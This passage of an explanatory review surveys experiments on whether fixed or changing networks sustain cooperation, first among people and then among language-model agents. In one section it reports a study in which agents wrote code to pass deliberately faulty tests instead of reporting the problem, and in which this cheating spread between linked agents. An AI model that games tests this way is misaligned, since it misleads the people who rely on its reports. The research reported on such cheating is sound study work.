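Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that cooperation had failed in earlier experiments because the benefits were too small. They tested the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, k. Each person on a virtual ring had the same number of neighbours on each side and played the donation game with each of them.

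In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and two neighbours each. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed but declined when the computer reshuffled them every round. The second experiment had 1,163 online players in groups of about 24, and set both b/c and k at 2, 4 or 6. After an initial drop, cooperation levelled off where b/c exceeded k and kept falling elsewhere. Rand and colleagues also measured r, which was clearly positive where b/c exceeded k and no different from zero elsewhere.

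The table compares these results with the earlier experiments. For games that don't have a simple b and c, it uses an equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues calculated from the payoffs.

| Fixed network | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours each | Did cooperation remain high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of about 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Rings of about 24, b/c above k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Levelled off after an initial drop |
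| Rings of about 24, b/c no higher than k | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No |
| Grid of 169 | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Grid of 625 | 5.67 | 4 | No |
| Unequal network of 604 | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | No |

The rule explains the failure on the grid of 169 people but not the failures on the two larger networks, where the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues reply that each of those networks had only one group, and that the players were high-school students, who may have experimented more than adults. That is possible, but clusters have many separate chances to form on a grid of 625 people.

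Experimenting does matter in theory, because a cooperator who tries free-riding at random can break up a cluster. On the rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to free-riding 5% of the time where b/c exceeded k, and 14% of the time where it did not. Rand and colleagues calculate that if players switch at random 5% of the time, b/c must exceed about 3.4 with two neighbours and 5 with four. All their successful combinations met these stricter limits.

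The rule might also work for reasons unrelated to copying. A cooperator on the ring pays kc in total and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates. If b is larger than kc, one cooperating neighbour covers the cost, so people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would keep cooperating. This explanation fits the rings but not the large grid, where cooperation declined even though a cooperator could never earn less than zero.

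The experiments therefore give good evidence that fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation among people when the benefit is large. The evidence that the limit lies exactly at k is weaker, because the difference in final cooperation was only just statistically significant after allowing for the size of b/c.

### Choosing and dropping partners

Cooperation can last with much smaller benefits if people can change partners. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested this with online groups of about 20. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the game. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, so b was only twice c. After each round, the computer picked some pairs at random. One member of each pair learned what the other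 had just done and could then make or break a link between them.

When links could change between 10% of pairs each round, cooperation declined much as it did on a fixed network, but it remained stable when they could change between 30%. People tended to break links with free-riders and form links with cooperators, as the rewiring models assume. The results also seemed to support those models' prediction that links must change fast enough for cooperation to survive.

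Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found no such threshold. In their games, 24 people played 12 rounds and chose whom to approach or drop. Either person could end a link, but both had to agree to form one. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation well above its level on a fixed network, and more frequent changes added progressively less. Cooperation generally stayed between 80% and 100% until the last few rounds, when it collapsed. The players knew when the game would end, unlike individuals in most network models.

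Players seldom dropped free-riders, and only about 10% of their changes were deletions. Cooperators also accepted around 40% of the proposals they received from free-riders. The payoffs help explain this. A cooperator earned 4 from another cooperator and lost 1 to a free-rider, so a cooperator with one change to make gained more by adding a cooperator than by dropping a free-rider. Sorting came mainly from cooperators avoiding new links with free-riders, and from free-riders seldom approaching cooperators.

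Wang and colleagues then raised the cooperator's loss to 5 and made two linked free-riders lose 1 each. Dropping a free-rider now saved more than a new cooperator would bring in. The share of deletions rose to 22%, and in seven of nine games cooperation was above 90% for at least nine of the 12 rounds. The larger loss also made cooperating riskier, so cooperation could easily have fallen.

Sorting can't explain all the cooperation in these games. When players could make several changes per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. In a complete network of 24, r is −1/23, because a cooperator isn't its own neighbour. Cooperation was also higher than on fixed networks from the first round, before anyone could change a link. People probably cooperated partly because they expected others to avoid free-riders. They were also well practised, as only 108 people filled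 the places in 94 games, an average of about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues allowed for experience in their statistics, but newcomers might not anticipate the consequences of free-riding as well.

### Clustering or the freedom to leave?

When people change partners, clusters form and free-riders lose links at the same time, so it is hard to tell which sustains cooperation. David Melamed, Ashley Harrell and Brent Simpson separated the two in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), which involved 2,675 participants. Some networks started with tightly linked groups and others with random links. Within each kind, some people could change partners and others could not. Crane's *Want people to work together?* (2018) describes 16-round games of about 25 players, who could pay 50 units to give someone else 100.

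Starting in a cluster predicted more cooperation when links were fixed, but made no difference when people could change them. Some players also saw labels showing how often others had cooperated. The labels influenced whom they chose as partners, but not how much they cooperated. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson attribute the higher cooperation to the ability to change partners.

They also dropped a rule used in most of these experiments, that players must treat all their neighbours alike. Under that rule, a player can punish one free-rider only by also withdrawing help from neighbours who cooperate. When players could decide separately for each partner, fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones. This suggests that the poor results on fixed grids came partly from a restriction that people seldom face in daily life.

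However, in a 2011 experiment by Katrin Fehl and colleagues, *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, people also played a separate repeated game with each partner, and they still cooperated more when they could break links. The remaining links formed clusters made up mainly of cooperators. So the freedom to leave can support cooperation even when people can respond to each partner individually.

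Many real relationships, such as those with family or close colleagues, are hard to end. The University of South Carolina's *The Social Structural Foundations of Reputation, Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior* (2019) describes another experiment by Melamed's team, in which people could break some of their links but not others. Having breakable links increased cooperation in the unbreakable ones too. The team's explanation is that people who cooperate more after changing some of their partners carry this behaviour over to their other partners.

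### Moving between places and groups

People can also change their neighbours by moving. In the experiment from *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 20 people shared a virtual grid of 64 squares. In each round they chose whether to cooperate and could then move one step into an empty square, without knowing who would end up next to them. Cooperation began at around 40% and fell to around 20%, about the same as in earlier experiments on fixed grids.

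Small clusters of cooperators appeared in most sessions but lasted only a few rounds. The cooperators at the edges grew tired of being exploited and either moved away or began to free-ride. Both cooperators and free-riders tended to stay where there were more cooperators, much as the Walk Away rule assumes. But in that model, cooperators who leave a bad group keep cooperating in the next one, whereas many of the volunteers stopped cooperating before they found more cooperative neighbors.

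Free-riders can also follow cooperators. In 1999 the economists Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let people in a public goods experiment move between groups or start new ones. The more cooperative players kept moving away from the less cooperative ones, who followed them, much as simulated free-riders chase cooperators across a grid. A cooperator who moves away gains only until the others arrive. On a changing network where new links need consent, however, cooperators can refuse to link with their pursuers.

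Moving away from free-riders can still produce some sorting. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* analysed an online game in which players formed groups. Cooperators left groups more often than free-riders did, which the study interprets as a search for more cooperative groups. Some groups contained only free-riders, but every group with cooperators also had free-riders to exploit them, so the sorting was only partial.

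### Sorting people by how cooperative they are

If assortment works as Hamilton's rule suggests, cooperative people should do better when an experimenter groups them together. Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017) measured how cooperative people were, then formed groups either at random or from people with similar tendencies (*Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*). More cooperative people were considerably more successful in the sorted groups, but cooperativeness and success were unrelated in the random groups.

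Sorting also changed how people behaved. The most cooperative people gave more than they did in random groups, and the least cooperative gave less, as one would expect of conditional cooperators. This widens the difference in how much help the two kinds of people receive, so a model that fixes everyone's behaviour would underestimate the effect of sorting.

The researchers told some of the sorted groups how cooperative their members were, and were surprised that this had no effect on cooperation. Perhaps people learned enough from watching what the others did. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson's labels also did not change the level of cooperation, even though their players could use them to choose partners.

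### Choice, influence or shared surroundings?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only that people who live or work together cooperate to a similar degree. These people may have chosen companions like themselves or adjusted to the companions they had. They may also share conditions that affect everyone's generosity, such as a season when food is scarce.

Experiments can separate these explanations. On Rand and colleagues' fixed rings, nobody could choose their neighbours and everyone in a group faced the same payoffs, so the assortment must have come from people changing their behaviour. Jordan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that put people with new strangers every round. Those who had met generous groups gave more in later rounds, which shows that people can be influenced by companions they didn't choose.

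Jordan and colleagues then looked for influence between neighbours in the 2011 experiment with changing links. They conclude that free-riding spread between neighbours on every kind of network, while cooperation spread only where links were relatively fixed. On fast-changing networks, free-riders often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract new partners. But the evidence that cooperation spread differently on these networks is mixed, because over all rounds together, free-riders there were also more likely to switch if more of their neighbours cooperated.

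People can also choose partners for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020), in *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, let people choose partners by a shared identity, by reputation for cooperating, or by both. Preferring partners with the same identity increased cooperation, even after accounting for reputation and the freedom to change partners, but it also separated the groups. An identity can therefore work somewhat like the tags in Hammond and Axelrod's model, although the people who shared it were not relatives.

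The best-known field evidence comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who live in camps. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, mapped their social ties and asked them to play a public goods game. Donations varied a lot between camps but little within them, the pattern that selection between groups requires. People also tended to be tied to others like themselves, but a single survey can't show whether generous people had sought each other out.

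Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed the Hadza over several years in which many people changed camps. The differences between camps persisted, but individuals did not stay generous from one year to the next. The best predictor of how much someone gave was how much their current campmates gave, and people who gave similar amounts were not especially likely to live together later. This suggests that the differences between camps came more from campmates' influence or local conditions than from people's choice of campmates.

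The distinction matters for evolution. Suppose 80% of people give in half the camps and 20% in the other half, which makes the self-counted r 0.36 at any one time. If people move at random every year and adopt the habits of each new camp, someone inclined to give spends as many years in stingy camps as anyone else, and receives no more help over a lifetime. Influence favours such a person only if their giving leads others to give more, as happens between partners who copy each other in Van Cleve and Akçay's model.

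## Does network structure protect cooperation among AI agents?

In evolutionary models, cooperation spreads when cooperators leave more offspring or when others copy them. AI agents built on language models have no offspring, but a type of agent could still spread if agents copy their neighbours, developers retrain models on the work of successful agents, or users switch to whichever agents earn them the most. If none of these happens, agents may still change their behaviour from round to round, but no type becomes more common, so a rule such as b/c > k does not apply.

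In many experiments, each agent runs on an unchanging model that reads a description of the last round and chooses its next move. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a population of rule-based agents, which copy the strategies of peers with higher payoffs, and one of language-model agents, which read about their peers' results and decide for themselves what to do. De Curtò and de Zarza consider the lack of evolutionary mechanisms a weakness of such simulations and propose a design that adds them.

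An experiment tests assortment only if it shows whether cooperators receive more help than free-riders. To test the evolutionary argument, it must also show whether this difference makes cooperation spread.

### Language models in place of people

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling each agent to pretend to be human. In small groups, people had cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same, but GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours kept changing.

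On larger rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and b/c was above 2, but much less when it had more neighbours. GPT-4's results resemble the rule that b/c must exceed k, but the agents, like people, could have been responding to the payoffs alone, without any clusters forming.

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran a larger comparison of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 625-player grid from the earlier human experiment. As in that experiment, players earned 7 each for mutual cooperation, 10 for exploiting a cooperator, and zero otherwise. The agents chose between "green" and "brown", which made them less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma.

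The models differed widely under the same conditions. Qwen3 32B cooperated the most, and Llama models with altered alignment training behaved differently from the originals. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers also tested it on the unequal network of 604 players and with neighbours that changed every round.

| Network | People's cooperation | Llama 4's cooperation |
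|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% |
| Unequal network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Unequal network, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% |

Like people, the agents cooperated at similar levels on the two fixed networks. When agents kept the same neighbours, cooperation was about 5 percentage points higher on the grid but 5 points lower on the unequal network. The averages seem to come from single runs, so neither gap is good evidence that fixed links help or harm cooperation.

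The agents' average cooperation rates also came from different patterns of individual behaviour than people's. On the grid, the chance that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. After free-riding, agents on the grid responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Their individual cooperation rates also varied much less than people's. On the unequal network, identical players cooperating at random with the same fixed probability would have matched the human variation better than the language model did. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved some of these comparisons but did not remove the mismatch.

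This matters because populations with the same average rate of cooperation can have very different levels of assortment. If everyone cooperates at random 29% of the time, r is zero, apart from chance variation. The conditional cooperators in our earlier calculation also settle at 29%, but on a fixed network they would tend to cooperate next to one another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment is therefore a weak test of whether clusters protect cooperation, though it is a good test of whether language models can stand in for people.

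### Cooperative hubs

Agents with many links could influence a network more than agents with few. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 agents personalities from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All the agents in the main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and could choose a different move for each neighbour. When they played in pairs, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. The thinking types earned more, as free-riders usually do in random pairs.

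Qiu then changed the personalities of the five agents with the most links in a network with hubs. Cooperation was 67.5% when these agents had a cooperative personality, 43.8% when personalities were assigned at random, and 28.0% when they had an uncooperative one. This is a large effect for a tenth of the agents, but they have far more than a tenth of the links, and Qiu counts a link as cooperative if both agents cooperate. If the hubs were on half of all links, a rise of 47 percentage points on those links would account for the full 24-point difference between cooperative and random personalities, even if nothing changed between the other agents. The result shows that the hubs' personalities affect the network's average cooperation, but not that cooperation spreads from the hubs or that cooperators find each other.

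Qiu also compared networks of different shapes. Cooperation was highest, at 48%, on a "regular" network where everyone had four neighbours, and lowest, at 37%, on one with many random shortcuts. Qiu argues that shortcuts let free-riders reach clusters of cooperators that a regular network would have protected. The network measurements don't fit this explanation well. In the regular network, only about 9% of an agent's pairs of neighbours were linked to each other, the lowest of the four networks. In a network with fewer shortcuts, 34% were linked, but cooperation was slightly lower than in the regular network. Something other than tightly linked neighbourhoods must explain why the regular network did best.

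The agents did respond to their surroundings. When Qiu stopped telling them how many of their neighbours had cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%. Removing their history with each partner made little difference.

### Choosing a group

Agents might sort themselves if they could choose their groups. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents a choice between two public goods groups in each of 15 rounds. Only members of one group could pay to reward or punish each other. All seven agents in a run used the same model.

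Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose that group 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens. This difference is not sorting, because the two models never played together. If all seven agents join the same group, their choice also doesn't separate cooperators from free-riders.

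Sorting could have occurred in runs where the agents' choices and contributions both varied. The table shows the three models with the clearest split. A high contribution is at least 15 tokens, and a low one is at most 5.

| Model | Chose sanctions | High contributions | Chose no sanctions | Low contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28% | 24% | 72% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 44% | 52% | 51% |
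| o3-mini at its high reasoning setting | 70% | 66% | 30% | 30% |

The percentages would match this closely if contributors chose sanctions and free-riders avoided them, or if all seven agents joined the group with sanctions and contributed in some rounds, then all left and free-rode in others. In the second case, cooperators would never be separated from free-riders. That case is plausible because o1-mini's contributions and use of sanctions declined over time, while the other two models switched back and forth. Sanctions can also make an agent contribute more, so even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show that cooperative agents had sought each other out.

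Agents may also be reluctant to move. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents were split into two groups with arbitrary names. They did not leave for a richer group on their own, even when moving was free, though many agents using weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. A rule like Walk Away can't sort agents if they don't move.

### When successful agents spread

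Some experiments include a form of reproduction. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models had written strategies for both instructions in advance. Agents played in random groups, and users tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more.

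In a 20-round public goods game with b twice c, 40% of users ended up with the group-minded instruction in groups of four, but only 11% did in groups of 64. Random changes alone would have left each of the two instructions at 50%, so selection worked against the group-minded one even in groups of four.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance. As Hamilton's model of random groups showed, this isn't enough for agents that always cooperate. But many of the group-minded strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. Consider agents that cooperate in the first round and then continue only if everyone else in the group has cooperated. Against agents that always free-ride, they spread when

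19x^(N − 1) > 1 − 2/N,

where x is their share of the population and N is the group size. They need to start above 30% in groups of four and above 95% in groups of 64. As with tit for tat, repeated play creates assortment in behaviour, but it does so much more easily in small groups.

How widely agents compete also matters. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models contribute to a pool in groups of six. If the pool missed its target, the players risked losing everything they had kept. They then used the measured payoffs to simulate users switching to more successful models.

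When one group of six made up the whole population, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its partners. At a 90% risk of loss, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which usually contributed exactly its share. In the single group, r is always −0.2, because a cooperator isn't its own partner. With partners drawn at random from 30 agents, r is −0.03, and competition also extends beyond the group. These results support the theory's point about the scale of competition, although the agents had no lasting network.

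In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks while their prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation was highest on networks with hubs, but it also persisted, with large swings, when every agent was linked to every other. Clusters can't form in a fully connected network, so repeated play was probably enough to sustain some cooperation.

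A change in agents' behavior across generations may not come from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the top-earning half of the agents survived each generation and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their strategies. Cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those using GPT-4o. But a model might write more generous strategies each generation regardless of which agents survived. The 2026 study therefore adds a comparison without selection, and experiments on networks need one too.

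### Links that spread cheating

Copying doesn't have to depend on success. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents learn from each other to cheat on programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task, but some wrote code to pass the faulty test.

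For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first task, when honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

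In the first round after the planted cheater cheated, 11% of agents cheated, although only its six neighbours, about 2% of a network, could have seen it. Most of the cheaters must therefore have started without seeing another agent cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

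Experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw provide stronger evidence for copying. Adding one accepted cheat to a record of teammates' work raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 similar trials, so what spreads between linked agents also depends on the model.

The difference between 44% and 2% measures how an agent behaves after seeing its neighbours, not the assortment r. No agent's payoff depended on what its neighbours did, so even if honest agents had mostly honest neighbours, this gave them no advantage that could help honesty spread. The experiment shows that harmful behaviour can spread through a link even if it brings no greater reward than honesty.

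Clustering might still slow such behaviour down, because copying reaches fewer new agents at each step when an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. In Vaid's clustered networks, at most 36 agents are within three steps of the planted cheater, compared with up to 186 in the random ones. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment was too small to give a reliable comparison. Warnings from honest agents had a clearer effect, holding cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

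The models didn't change during any of this. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if developers trained later models on them. Cheating could then spread in a way closer to reproduction, and removing the original links wouldn't stop it.

### Changing the links

An AI system can also influence the links between people. McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a "social planner" in simulations and then let it recommend which links people should make or break. Groups of 16 ended the game with 77.7% cooperation under the planner, compared with 42.8% on fixed networks.

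The planner moved free-riders into small neighbourhoods of cooperators rather than simply separating the two groups, and this encouraged the free-riders to cooperate. Such moves lower assortment because they give free-riders more help. If individuals could never change type, this would only benefit the free-riders, but people can change their behaviour.

Later experiments with language models have tried to influence a group by changing its members instead of its links, as Qiu did with hubs. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one agent trained to cooperate could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. Without conversation, generous partners can have the opposite effect. In Huynh and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only about half its fair share when its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which usually gave more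 than theirs. A planner that surrounds free-riders with cooperators could therefore fail with some AI agents, even though it worked with people.
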